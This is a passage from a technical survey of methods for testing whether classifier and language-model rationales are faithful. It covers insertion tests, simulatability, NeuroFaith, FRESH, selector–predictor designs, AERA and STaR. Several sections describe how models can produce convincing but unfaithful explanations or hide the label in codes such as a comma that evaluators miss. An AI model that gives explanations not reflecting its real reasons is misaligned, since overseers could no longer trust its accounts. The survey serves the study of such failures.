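The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) measures how far inserting a word shifts the classifier's label probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The CCT score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word (1 or 0). The original insertion test counts a shift from 49% to 51% if it changes the predicted label, but does not count a shift from 1% to 49% if another label remains the most probable. The CCT gives the second shift much more weight.

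The drawback is that the CCT needs the probability of every label, which commercial language models often don't provide. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) replaced the distance with a yes or no for whether the label changed in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, the largest study of these tests. They call the result the phi-CCT, after the phi coefficient, the usual correlation between two yes-or-no variables. They ran it on 75 language models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. The phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, so the probabilities add little on average.

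Two of their examples come from the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In one, a teacher is trying to have her class "exultantly" enjoy a field trip. Adding "exultantly" changed the label from neutral to contradiction, and the rationale mentioned the word. In the other, somebody enters a "greyish" building while an older man sweeps the ground, and the model must decide whether the man is outdoors. Adding "greyish" changed the prediction from neutral (99.8%) to entailment (93.8%). The rationale said that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which was just as true before the word was added. The second example is more informative because a reader who knew nothing about the model would guess that "exultantly" mattered, but not that "greyish" did.

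#### The effect of verbosity

Siegel and colleagues also asked some of the models for shorter or longer explanations, and the shorter ones tended to get better correlation scores. This happens because insertions rarely change the label. On the absurd-sentence task, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's label. A long rationale mentions many words that didn't matter along with more of the few that did.

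Let h be the share of label-changing words that the rationales mention, f the share of the other words that they mention, and k the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Siegel and colleagues show that:

phi-CCT = √k (h − f) / √[(kh + f)(k(1 − h) + 1 − f)]

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 insertions change the label. These invented figures are for one model with two styles of rationale:

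| Style | Mentions of the 20 that mattered | Mentions of the other 980 | Insertion test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 20 | 40% | 0.32 |
| Long | 18 | 196 | 90% | 0.24 |

The long rationales score better on the insertion test and the short ones on the phi-CCT. Neither ranking is obviously wrong. A developer looking for a hidden bias may want the long rationales despite the clutter, while a student wants to know the two or three things that decided the mark.

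Siegel and colleagues propose another score, F-AUROC, that avoids this choice. It is the area under the curve of h plotted against f for several requested lengths. The area is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. The two styles in the table would together score about 0.88. F-AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the label-changing insertions are.

Within each family, larger models did better on F-AUROC, and models that were more accurate at the tasks tended to do better on all the scores. This is encouraging, but Siegel and colleagues caution that on ordinary commonsense questions, an accurate model's real reasons probably resemble those a person would find convincing. A model that simply writes plausible rationales will therefore often be faithful by luck. These datasets contain few of the cases that matter most for safety, in which people would object to the model's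 real reason.

A high correlation shows that a model's rationales carry some information about which words matter. It doesn't show that any single rationale is faithful, or that the rationale describes the word's role correctly. A low correlation may just mean that the rationales are wordy. A program could also do well with no access to the classifier. The inserted words are always adjectives or adverbs, so the program could write "The mark depends on 'slowly'", naming whichever adjective or adverb looks oddest. Odd words probably change labels more often than ordinary ones, so the correlation would be positive.

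### Predicting the label from the rationale

Simulatability is the degree to which a rationale helps a reader predict the classifier's label. Atanasova and colleagues trace its use for free-text rationales to Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), and note that the reader may be a person or another model. The basic score is a subtraction:

simulatability = accuracy with text and rationale − accuracy with text alone

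The reader has to predict the label that the classifier gave, even when that label is wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the prediction was instead about a case slightly different from the one explained.

The obvious problem is that a rationale can make the label perfectly predictable without giving any reason for it, as "This answer deserves 2 points" does. The leak can also be subtler. Hsia and colleagues describe a program that gives a full stop as the rationale for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. A reader that has seen enough examples can recover the labels perfectly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns of a similar failure, in which one network writes text that a second network can decode but no human can read. It proposes testing an explanation against something the explanation can't influence.

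In their correction, Hase and colleagues sort rationales into leaking and non-leaking groups. A rationale counts as leaking if the reader can predict the label from it without seeing the text. They calculate the gain in accuracy for each group, then average the two gains, weighting the groups equally regardless of size.

Suppose 80 out of 100 rationales leak the label. With the text alone, the reader correctly predicts 60% of labels in each group. The leaking rationales raise this to 100%, a gain of 40 points, while the others lower it to 55%, a loss of 5. The uncorrected gain is 31 points because most of the rationales leak. The corrected score weights the two groups equally, which gives (40 − 5) / 2 = 17.5 points. The correction reduces the reward for leaking but doesn't remove it. Discarding every leaking rationale would also discard good ones, because a good reason often reveals the label,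 as in "The reviewer calls it the worst film of the year."

An unfaithful rationale can pass even without leaking the mark. Suppose the rationale for classifier B's score on the plant answer is "Needing air doesn't count as carbon dioxide entering the leaves." This sentence alone doesn't reveal the mark, but a reader who also has the student's answer and the marking scheme can count the remaining two elements and correctly predict 2 points. The reader has learned how to mark the answer, and the prediction is correct only because B, which counts words, happens to give the same score.

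Failures are also hard to interpret. If the label is obvious from the text, even a perfectly faithful rationale can't improve the reader's accuracy. And a teacher who reads "The answer has 32 words" may not know that this means 2 points.

Researchers have tried to detect leaks in extractive rationales with a separate evaluator, a model trained to predict the correct label from texts with random words missing. They hope it will do badly on rationales that merely encode the label. Hsia and colleagues defeated one such evaluator, EVAL-X, with a program that took the classifier's label and selected words from the text that were typical of that label in the training set. Given ten of these words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews for the leak to go undetected. The program used no other information from the classifier, so a rationale can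 pass this test even if it is based only on the label.

### Looking inside the network

All of these tests use only the classifier's input text and output label. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) therefore describes such methods as tests of self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. No such test could distinguish classifier A from the lookup table T.

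Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, a method first released in 2025, try to check a language model's explanation against its internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each word at each layer. For text classification, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. A second language model reads the explanation and picks out the concepts it names, choosing from a fixed list for the task.
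2. For each concept, the researchers take texts with and without it and average the internal numbers for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction that stands for the concept.
3. While the model classifies the text, they subtract more and more of that direction from its internal numbers and record the probability of the label it chose.
4. The faithfulness score is the share of the named concepts that turn out to matter.

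In the third step, they fit a straight line to the probabilities and treat a slope that isn't statistically significant as zero. (Their formula counts slopes above zero, which taken literally means that erasing the concept made the label more likely. They presumably mean the size of the fall.)

The tests used AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and Ledgar, a set of legal documents. The table gives average faithfulness scores, in percent, separately for texts the model classified correctly and texts it classified incorrectly.

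| Model | AG News, correct | AG News, incorrect | Ledgar, correct | Ledgar, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0 | 92.3 | 56.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6 | 84.1 | 94.8 | 84.4 |

Explanations of correct labels scored higher than explanations of incorrect ones in six of the eight comparisons, sometimes by very little. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma did much better on news than the 27-billion one, and the three Gemma models scored similarly on legal documents when their labels were correct. A common fault on AG News was citing business concepts for an article the model had labelled "world", or the reverse.

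A high score is evidence that the named concepts, or something close to them, affect the label inside the model, which is more than the other tests can offer. One weakness is that the score covers only the concepts the explanation names. Suppose a model that marks answers relies mostly on their length and very slightly on whether they mention water. The explanation "The answer mentions water" would score 100% because the one concept it names has a small effect, even though it leaves out length.

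The second problem is that the direction for a concept also includes any other difference between the two groups of texts. Student answers that mention light are probably longer on average than answers that don't. If classifier B were a language model, subtracting the "light" direction might also subtract some length, and the mark would fall. An explanation that cites light would then pass the test, even though mentions of light don't affect B's marks.

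A low score can also have causes other than an unfaithful rationale. The list of concepts may be too crude, or the model may represent a concept in a way that a single direction can't capture. Bhan and colleagues avoid the worst cases by using only texts whose concepts they can detect inside the model, so their figures provide little evidence about other texts. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

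### When the tests disagree

The results of these tests don't tend to agree, as they should if the tests all measured the same thing imperfectly. The best evidence comes from Siegel and colleagues, who applied several scores to the same outputs, including explanations written after the answer and reasoning written before it. Across the combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the original insertion test explained only 9% of the variation in the CCT. The two tests use the same inserted words and rationales, but differ in how they measure a word's effect and in whether mentioning an unimportant word counts against the rationale. The phi-CCT measures effects by changes of label, as the original test does, and still tracks the CCT closely, so the treatment of unimportant words must account for most of the disagreement.

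Atanasova and colleagues provide another example. They tested four set-ups on the task with absurd sentences, and these are the shares of test items on which each test found an unfaithful rationale:

| Set-up | Inserting words | Rebuilding the input |
|---|---|---|
| One model for both, rationale written without the label | 48.2% | 36.9% |
| One model for both, rationale written for the predicted label | 42.9% | 40.3% |
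| Separate models, one rationale, then the label | 48.7% | 22.7% |
| Separate models, one rationale for each possible label | 51.9% | 28.5% |

The set-up with the fewest failures on the first test has the most on the second. The differences in the first column are modest, but someone who ran only the first test would still recommend a different set-up from someone who ran only the second.

Even the two ERASER scores can rank methods differently. On language inference, DeYoung and colleagues found that words chosen by attention were slightly better than random words on comprehensiveness (0.105 compared with 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 compared with 0.487). The effect of model size also seems to depend on the test. Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness improved steadily with size within model families. Bhan and colleagues did not, but they used different tasks and far fewer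 models.

Some disagreement between faithfulness scores is reasonable, because a rationale can fail in different ways and each score depends on how heavily it penalizes each one. A rationale can name everything that mattered but hide it among things that didn't, or name one real cause and omit the main one. Averaging the scores wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the average would depend on which tests were included. Choosing a test for the mistake one most wants to catch is more useful. For a student's appeal, that mistake might be a rationale about carbon dioxide when the mark really depended on length. Adding a sentence about carbon dioxide to the answer, then one about football, and comparing their effects on the mark would catch this more directly than any of the published scores.

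## Rationales selected from the input text

One response to the weaknesses of these tests is to give the classifier only the rationale, a design called select-then-predict. If a classifier has to label a film review from the words "a wonderful cast", the rest of the review seems unable to influence the label. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) presents the best-known version of this design.

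### A selector and a predictor

The design uses two neural networks. The selector reads the whole text and decides whether to keep each word, and the predictor outputs the label. The two networks train together and learn from the labels alone, without examples of good rationales.

Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews, whose writers had also rated each beer's look, smell and so on from 0 to 5 stars. They rescaled the stars to run from 0 to 1. Let y be the writer's rating and z_t be 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The predictor's output ŷ(z) depends on which words it gets. For a single rating, the cost of a selection is:

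cost(z) = (ŷ(z) − y)² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The squared error penalises inaccurate predictions. The λ₁ term penalises every kept word, and the λ₂ term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are among the settings Lei and colleagues used, a four-word phrase from the middle of a review adds 4 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0024 to the loss. Four scattered words add 0.0060, because they involve eight switches. Predicting a rating that is half a star out adds 0.01, so accuracy still matters most.

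In one review, the selector should select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the reason for five stars for looks. Lei and colleagues tested such selections on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. For looks, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about looks, compared with 80.6% of words chosen by attention weights. The figures for smell were 95.1% and 88.4%. This is evidence of plausibility, since the test compares the selection with what people consider relevant. Ratings for different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together, so praise for the taste might have predicted the rating for looks quite well. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of reviews where the ratings diverged.

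### Why the selector is hard to train

Training a neural network normally involves calculating how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. This method doesn't directly work for selecting words, because each word is either kept or dropped and the selection can't change slightly. Trying every selection is also impractical, since a review of average length in this dataset has 145 words and therefore more than 10^43 possible selections.

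Lei and colleagues had the selector output a probability for each selection and minimised the expected cost. The gradient for the selector's weights θ is then:

∇_θ E[cost(z)] = E[cost(z) · ∇_θ log p(z | x)]

In practice, the program draws a few selections at random, calculates the loss for each, and makes those with lower loss more likely. This method, REINFORCE, works but is noisy. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained one version of the model on single sentences from film reviews, changing only the random starting point. Its F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The selector also tended to keep either everything or nothing, so they had to impose a fixed length.

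Many later models, including the one in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), use Gumbel-softmax to avoid random yes-or-no draws during training. The selector gives each word a value between 0 and 1, so small adjustments have an effect and training is smoother. The two networks can still get stuck on a poor selection. If the predictor adapts to that selection early on, further training may do little to change it.

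### FRESH: training the stages separately

Jain and colleagues' own solution, FRESH, stops the two networks from training together:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score how much each word matters to it, using attention weights, gradients or any other method.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous stretch, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept words only.

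The table compares F1 scores for the best version of each method.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

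FRESH loses little accuracy on long film reviews but a lot on single sentences, which contain less repetition. Its accuracy also depends on the scoring method. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), a FRESH classifier that used DeepLift for scoring reached 97.1 on Yelp reviews, slightly above the 96.9 for full texts.

*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found no consistent relationship between how well a scoring method explains the first classifier, as measured by sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and the accuracy of the FRESH classifier trained on the words it selects. This is plausible because the FRESH classifier is a different model and can learn to use words that the first one ignored.

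Jain and colleagues also showed people the selections and asked them for the label. People labeled 92% of film reviews correctly from a continuous stretch chosen by FRESH, compared with 84% from a random stretch of the same length and 99% from words that human annotators had marked. On reading comprehension, the figures were 69%, 65% and 87%, so FRESH's choices were barely more useful than random ones for that task.

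"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction" describes FRESH as faithful by construction because the method trains a new classifier that receives only the words selected from the input. The paper also acknowledges that the method can't explain why it selected those words or how the classifier uses them.

### A comma that means "positive"

This guarantee has a gap because the selector processes the whole text and can therefore use the kind of punctuation code that Hsia and colleagues described. For example, if it keeps a comma whenever it classifies a film review as positive, the predictor soon learns to treat the comma as a sign of a positive review.

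In the review "The cast is wonderful, and the songs are lovely", a selector that picks real evidence might keep "lovely". With the same λ values as before, selecting any single token from the middle of the text adds a penalty of 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015. Some negative reviews also contain "lovely", so the predictor might output only 0.9, where 1 means certainly positive. The squared error is then 0.01 and the total loss 0.0115. If the selector instead keeps the comma as a code for positive reviews, the predictor can safely output 1, and the total loss is 0.0015. The training objective therefore favours the comma, as long as the selector classifies reviews accurately.

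The comma is still a faithful rationale for the predictor, which used nothing else, but not for the system as a whole, because the selector made the decision and the comma doesn't show why.

A rationale that consists of a comma is easy to notice, but other codes are harder to spot. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lists several that Jacovi and Goldberg had already described. The selector might take words from the beginning of the text for one label and from further on for the other, or vary the number of words with the label. A selector that has already classified "The wonderful cast can't save this mess" as negative could also keep only "mess", which looks like a good rationale even though the selector has already weighed the mess against the cast.

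### Evidence that selectors signal the label

Holvoet tested for signalling with FEVER, a dataset in which each text contains a claim and a Wikipedia passage, labelled by whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. Predicting the label reliably requires the claim. A BERT classifier given only the passages was right 53% of the time on the validation set, close to guessing.

Holvoet then trained selectors and predictors together, with a penalty for keeping any part of the claim. The best pair that kept 10% of the text kept none of the claim, yet its accuracy was 82%. The predictor had no access to the claim, so the selection must have carried information about the answer. When she gave the same selections to a separate classifier trained on full texts, accuracy was 49%. She calls the difference, here 33 percentage points, the degree of unfaithfulness.

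The penalty pushed the networks towards signalling, so this result shows only that they can learn to do it. The runs without the penalty are more worrying. The selector kept anywhere from 2% to 94% of the claim, depending on the random starting point, and some of the models that kept only 2% to 4% (on average, less than half a word of a ten-word claim) were still right 85% to 86% of the time. Other models worked as intended. The most accurate model at the 10% length kept 90% of the claim, and the separate classifier was almost as accurate on that model's selections as the model's own predictor was (84% compared with 87%).

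A classifier trained on full texts may do badly on fragments simply because they look odd, so the degree of unfaithfulness is a rough measure. The 82% figure is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that classifier. But it comes from one dataset and one version of the design, so how often signalling happens elsewhere is an open question.

### Proposed remedies

To discourage a private code, Holvoet trains the predictor to agree with the separate classifier about the selected words. Among the most accurate models that kept 20% of the text, this reduced the gap between the two classifiers from 7 points to 1, with no loss of accuracy. But among those that kept 10%, the gap rose from 3 points to 12.

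*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reviews several other fixes. Yu and colleagues added a third network that tries to predict the label from the discarded words, and trained the selector to make it fail. This stops the selector from keeping only the comma, because the third network could then predict the label from "wonderful" and "lovely". It is only a partial fix, since the selector could keep those words and use the comma as well. Liu and colleagues made the selector and the predictor share the part of the network that reads the text, hoping that both would respond to similar features.

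FRESH removes the incentive because its first classifier isn't trained to help the second. But the first classifier still processes the whole text, and its word scores may depend on the label it predicts. If it happened to give commas high scores in positive reviews, the second classifier would learn to use them to predict the label.

### Letting the classifier read everything

A selector can use commas to signal the label only if the predictor learns from the selections. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, avoid this problem by taking a trained classifier and searching for words that are enough for it to predict the same label. They call the method MaRC and first published it in 2023.

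Each word gets a mask value λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the word stays as it is, at 0 a meaningless padding symbol replaces it, and in between the two are blended. If x is the text and b the padding, the masked text and its complement are:

x̃ = λ·x + (1 − λ)·b

x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ)·x + λ·b

The program then adjusts the mask, leaving the classifier alone, to minimise

−L(x̃, c) + L(x̃ᶜ, c) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

where L is a score such as the log-probability of the label c. A good mask keeps words that give the label a high probability and leaves behind words that give it a low one. Ω_λ penalises keeping too much, and Ω_σ favours long stretches of text. To produce these stretches, each word passes some of its weight to its neighbours: w·exp(−d²/σ) to a word at distance d. If "good" has a weight of 4 and σ is 2, it adds about 2.4 to the word next to it and 0.5 to the one after that. This helps the mask to include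 the "not" in "not good".

Because the mask values are continuous, the search can use ordinary gradients and doesn't need to sample selections at random. But it is slow, taking hundreds of passes through the classifier, or two to three minutes per text with BERT.

The rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), also by Brinner and Zarrieß, removes this delay. A single network reads the full text and outputs the label and a mask for every possible label in one pass. During training, the masked texts go back through the same network, which scores them much as MaRC does. These scores are used to train the network to produce better masks, but it is never trained to classify masked texts, so it cannot learn to associate a lone comma with a label.

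The results are for film reviews. Overlap is an F1 score for agreement with the words people marked. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Method | Label F1 | Overlap | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | – | 0.326 | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.930 | 0.449 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| LIME | 0.965 | 0.361 | 0.005 | 0.603 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.965 | 0.390 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
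| MaRC | 0.965 | 0.404 | 0.036 | 0.478 |
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.466 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

RTP ranks first or ties for first in every column, but the faithfulness scores make it look better than it is. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how the probability changes, is bound to do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness because it measures nearly the same thing. RTP has the same advantage, since its training rewards masks that keep the label's probability high and complements that lower it.

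The comprehensiveness score of 0.210 makes the selector and predictor look worse than they should. It means that the discarded words would often have supported the same label, which is common in long reviews. The predictor normally never sees those words, so the score doesn't mean that it used them.

It is unclear whether RTP reduces accuracy. On a harder set of biology abstracts, its label F1 was 0.777, compared with 0.776 for a standard classifier, but in the 2024 version of the paper the figures were 0.710 and 0.748. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute such differences to variation between training runs. RTP also gives up the guarantee that made selectors attractive. Its classifier reads every word, so researchers must again test whether the highlighted words were decisive.

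### Scoring words after the fact

MaRC is one of many attribution methods, which score each word by its influence on an existing classifier's label. The methods that need the least compute use gradients, which measure how fast the label's score changes as the numbers representing a word change. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by those numbers. For the logistic regression example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, this gives exactly what each feature adds to z. For a large network, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, and removing a whole word can have quite a different effect.

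LIME makes larger changes to the text than gradient methods do. It deletes words from many copies of the text, records the classifier's probability for each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results to get a weight for each word. LIME needs only the probabilities, while gradient methods need access to the network's internals.

Attribution methods don't require a special classifier, and nothing downstream reads their output, so no code can develop. Their weakness is that the classifier saw the whole text, which Jain and colleagues explain is a problem for attention weights in particular. In a network like BERT, the vector for each word also carries information about the words around it, so a high weight on "cast" may reflect the "wonderful" next to it. FRESH can still use such scores because it needs them only to choose the words, not to explain the first classifier.

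### Asking a language model for the words

The easiest way to get an extractive rationale from a language model is to ask for one. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared this with attribution in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They asked models to list the most important words in a text, masked those words, and counted how often the label changed. They did the same with the top words from three attribution methods, masking as many words as human annotators had marked.

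At first the test hardly worked on language inference, because Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B almost never changed their label, even when the researchers masked the entire text. Llama 2 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time regardless of the input. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the models on the task and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of language inference labels that changed after this training.

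| Model | Words the model listed | Best attribution method | Random words | Words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |

For two of the three models, masking the words they listed had less effect than masking random ones. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so there was less to mask. The extra training may also have made the models worse at following the request; Llama 3's agreement with the human annotators fell from 43% to 30% on this task. On the other two tasks, fact-checking and guessing a doctor's specialty from a short biography, the best attribution method still beat prompting for every trained model, but by smaller margins.

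The biographies are a useful check because the models could already do that task without extra training. On that task, attribution did better for Mistral and Llama 2, but Llama 3's own list changed 36.9% of labels, compared with 28.8% for the best attribution method. Attribution therefore seems more faithful for most of these models, but all of them are small and old by current standards. Of the five models tested, GPT-4 Turbo agreed most with human annotators, but Fayyaz and colleagues couldn't compute attributions for it because its internals aren't public.

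Quotes may be useful even if they are unfaithful. Elbakian and Carton accept that a prompted quote needn't reflect how the model reached its label, and ask whether bad quotes can help identify incorrect labels. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro quote evidence and then classify up to 300 texts from each of five datasets. On three datasets, the models failed less than 5% of the time to produce any genuine quote. On long scientific articles, the failure rate was 40% for GPT-4 and 25% for Gemini.

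How strongly a poor quote suggests a wrong label depends on the task. For comments that might be personal attacks, the overlap (F1) between GPT-4's quotes and the human annotators' was 0.85 when its label was right and 0.15 when it was wrong. For reading comprehension, the figures were 0.71 and 0.59, and Gemini's were both 0.67. The scoring probably explains part of the large gap for personal attacks. Annotators mark nothing in a comment that isn't an attack, so if a model wrongly calls it one, anything it quotes counts as an error.

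A quote that differs from the annotators' choice isn't necessarily bad. When the models missed the evidence annotators had marked, they could usually still get the label right with that evidence deleted, so the text must have contained other clues.

The hope is that a moderator who sees the label "attack" next to a harmless sentence about barbecue will overturn the label. The experiments involved only models, so they don't show how often a real moderator would do so.

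## Rationales written from the input and the label

In conditioned generation (XY→R), a language model receives a text x and its label y and writes a rationale r in new sentences. The method is a cheap way to get rationales for training, which datasets of marked exam answers rarely include.

### How AERA produces its rationales

Li and colleagues built AERA in three stages, using four science and biology questions from a public collection of marked school answers. They first asked ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of March 2023) to mark each answer and give a reason. Every prompt contained the question, the key elements, the rubric and the student's answer. They compared three versions of the prompt by how well the marks agreed with the examiners'.

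| Prompt | Instructions | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Asks what score the answer should get and why | 49.68 |
| Complex | Also asks which key elements the answer matches and which rule of the rubric applies | 57.03 |
| Example | Shows several marked answers, each with its score and an examiner's reason | 64.36 |

With the simple and complex prompts, ChatGPT sometimes gave a mark out of 5 or 12, or two different marks in one rationale. The prompt with examples reduced these errors, so Li and colleagues used it from then on.

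All three prompts are X→YR, since ChatGPT chooses the mark itself. Even with the example prompt, ChatGPT agreed with the examiner on only 3,121 of the 5,235 training answers (60%). Li and colleagues assume that a rationale supports its mark when the mark is correct, which leaves the rationales for the other 2,114 answers in doubt. The second stage uses conditioned generation to repair these.

Some answers on which ChatGPT and the examiner disagree may have the wrong official mark. One answer that reads, in full, "In conclusion trial any" has 2 points. Li and colleagues treat the examiner's mark as a probable error if ChatGPT was highly confident and more than one point away from it. Otherwise they assume that ChatGPT was wrong, and give it the same prompt again with the examiner's mark filled in, so that it only has to write the reason. They therefore use this XY→R step only for answers that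 they assume ChatGPT mis-marked. They don't give the confidence threshold, so it is unclear how many rationales they rewrote.

In the third stage, they trained LongT5, a much smaller language model, on the resulting marks and rationales. LongT5 receives a new answer and outputs a mark followed by a rationale, so the finished system is X→YR and takes no examiner's mark as input.

In one repair, a student describing active transport had written that "an enzyme opens the cell membrane for an object to come in", using extra energy. ChatGPT first gave the whole answer 2 points and objected that the part about the enzyme was incorrect. When given the examiner's mark of 3, it dropped the objection and quoted the same passage as a correct match. The new rationale may well be closer to how the examiner read the answer, but the mark was the only information ChatGPT had about that reading. Li and colleagues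 acknowledge that if the official mark is wrong, this step forces ChatGPT to write a rationale that may make no sense.

### AERA's results

The finished system agreed with the examiners better than ChatGPT did (71.62 compared with 64.36), although plain classifiers without rationales still did better. Li and colleagues also trained LongT5 with parts of the repair stage left out:

| Training data | Quadratic weighted kappa |
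|---|---|
| Only answers that ChatGPT marked correctly | 61.23 |
| Rewritten rationales, but no corrected marks | 57.78 |
| Corrected marks, but no rewritten rationales | 57.75 |
| Both | 71.62 |

Rewriting the rationales without correcting the marks was worse on average than throwing the mis-marked answers away, probably because some of the rewritten rationales supported wrong marks. The exception was a question about stretching plastics, where throwing answers away left only 477 for training and rewriting raised kappa from 23.94 to 44.26.

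Two computer science doctoral students then judged rationales for 219 test answers. They found that AERA identified the matching key elements correctly 83% of the time and applied the rubric properly 94% of the time, compared with 52% and 86% for ChatGPT. They preferred AERA's rationale in 54% of cases and ChatGPT's in 23%. Their agreement was moderate on the first two criteria and only fair on preference, and neither had a background in exam marking. Li and colleagues call the rubric criterion "faithfulness", but the first two criteria both compare the rationale with the test answer, the rubric and the mark, so they measure grounding.

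Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to recover ChatGPT's mark from its rationale alone. Its accuracy was between 87% and 99%, depending on the question, and they conclude that the rationales are "somewhat faithful". This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a typical rationale begins "This response describes two additional pieces of information", which reveals the mark. A rationale written to justify a mark that an examiner had already given should pass this test just as easily.

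### Answer hints in STaR

AERA's repair resembles a step in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a method for improving a model's reasoning. The model, GPT-J, writes out its reasoning and then an answer for every training question. *STaR* keeps the reasoning if the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, *STaR* adds the correct one to the prompt as a hint and has the model try again. For the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", the hint is that "grocery cart" is correct.

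If the model now reaches the correct answer, Zelikman and colleagues remove the hint and add the new reasoning to the training set, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". They then train the original model on the reasoning produced with and without hints, and repeat the process. Without hints, the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails and would eventually stop improving.

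STaR reached 72.5% accuracy on a set of commonsense questions, 12.5 percentage points more than the same model trained on answers alone and almost as high as a model 30 times larger. These figures don't measure whether the rationales are faithful. The model wrote the hinted rationales only after failing to find the answer, so they can't be a record of how it found it.

### The independence argument

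The main objection to conditioned generation is that the writer doesn't have the information it would need. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, put it in terms of a classifier that picks a label and a separate generator that explains it: there is no reason for the explanation to match the classifier's actual reason. The objection can be made more precise. Let θ stand for everything inside the classifier. A writer that receives only x and y produces each rationale r with some probability p(r | x, y), and

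p(r | x, y, θ) = p(r | x, y)

In other words, once the text and the label are fixed, the rationale is statistically independent of the classifier's internals. The full argument has five steps:

1. The writer receives x and y, and no other information about the classifier.
2. The writer's own weights and random choices don't depend on the classifier either.
3. So if two classifiers give a text the same label, the writer produces the same rationale for both, or the same mixture of rationales if it samples at random.
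4. Two classifiers can give a text the same label for different reasons, as A and B do with the plant answer.
5. So the writer can't be reliably faithful to both.

Suppose a writer explains the plant answer's 2 points by key elements with probability q, and by length with probability 1 − q. Its rationale is faithful to A with probability q and to B with probability 1 − q. If the classifier is equally likely to be A or B, the chance of a faithful rationale is

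½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

whatever q is. A better prompt or a larger language model can change q, but this only trades faithfulness to one classifier for faithfulness to the other.

A rationale written from the input and the label can still be faithful. "The answer covers water and light" is a faithful rationale for A, and if most classifiers in use worked like A, rationales written on that assumption would usually be faithful. But we would have to study the classifiers to find out whether they do, because we can't tell from the rationales.

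The label also gives some information about how the classifier decided. When A gives only 2 points to the answer that says carbon dioxide enters "through the stomata", a careful writer could infer that A probably missed the mention of carbon dioxide. A surprising label rules out more explanations than an expected one, so conditioned generation may be more informative about a classifier's mistakes than about its routine decisions.

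AERA's rewritten rationales have no classifier to be faithful to, because the label comes from the examiner. At most, a rationale could explain the examiner's decision, but the prompt doesn't include the examiner's reasons for that answer.

### Where the premises fail

The second premise fails when the writer and the classifier share weights. If one language model chooses the mark and then explains it, changing its weights can change both the mark and the explanation. Whatever led to the mark may still be available inside the network while it writes the explanation. But the model might ignore that information and reread the answer to find a plausible reason, so shared weights make a faithful rationale possible without guaranteeing one.

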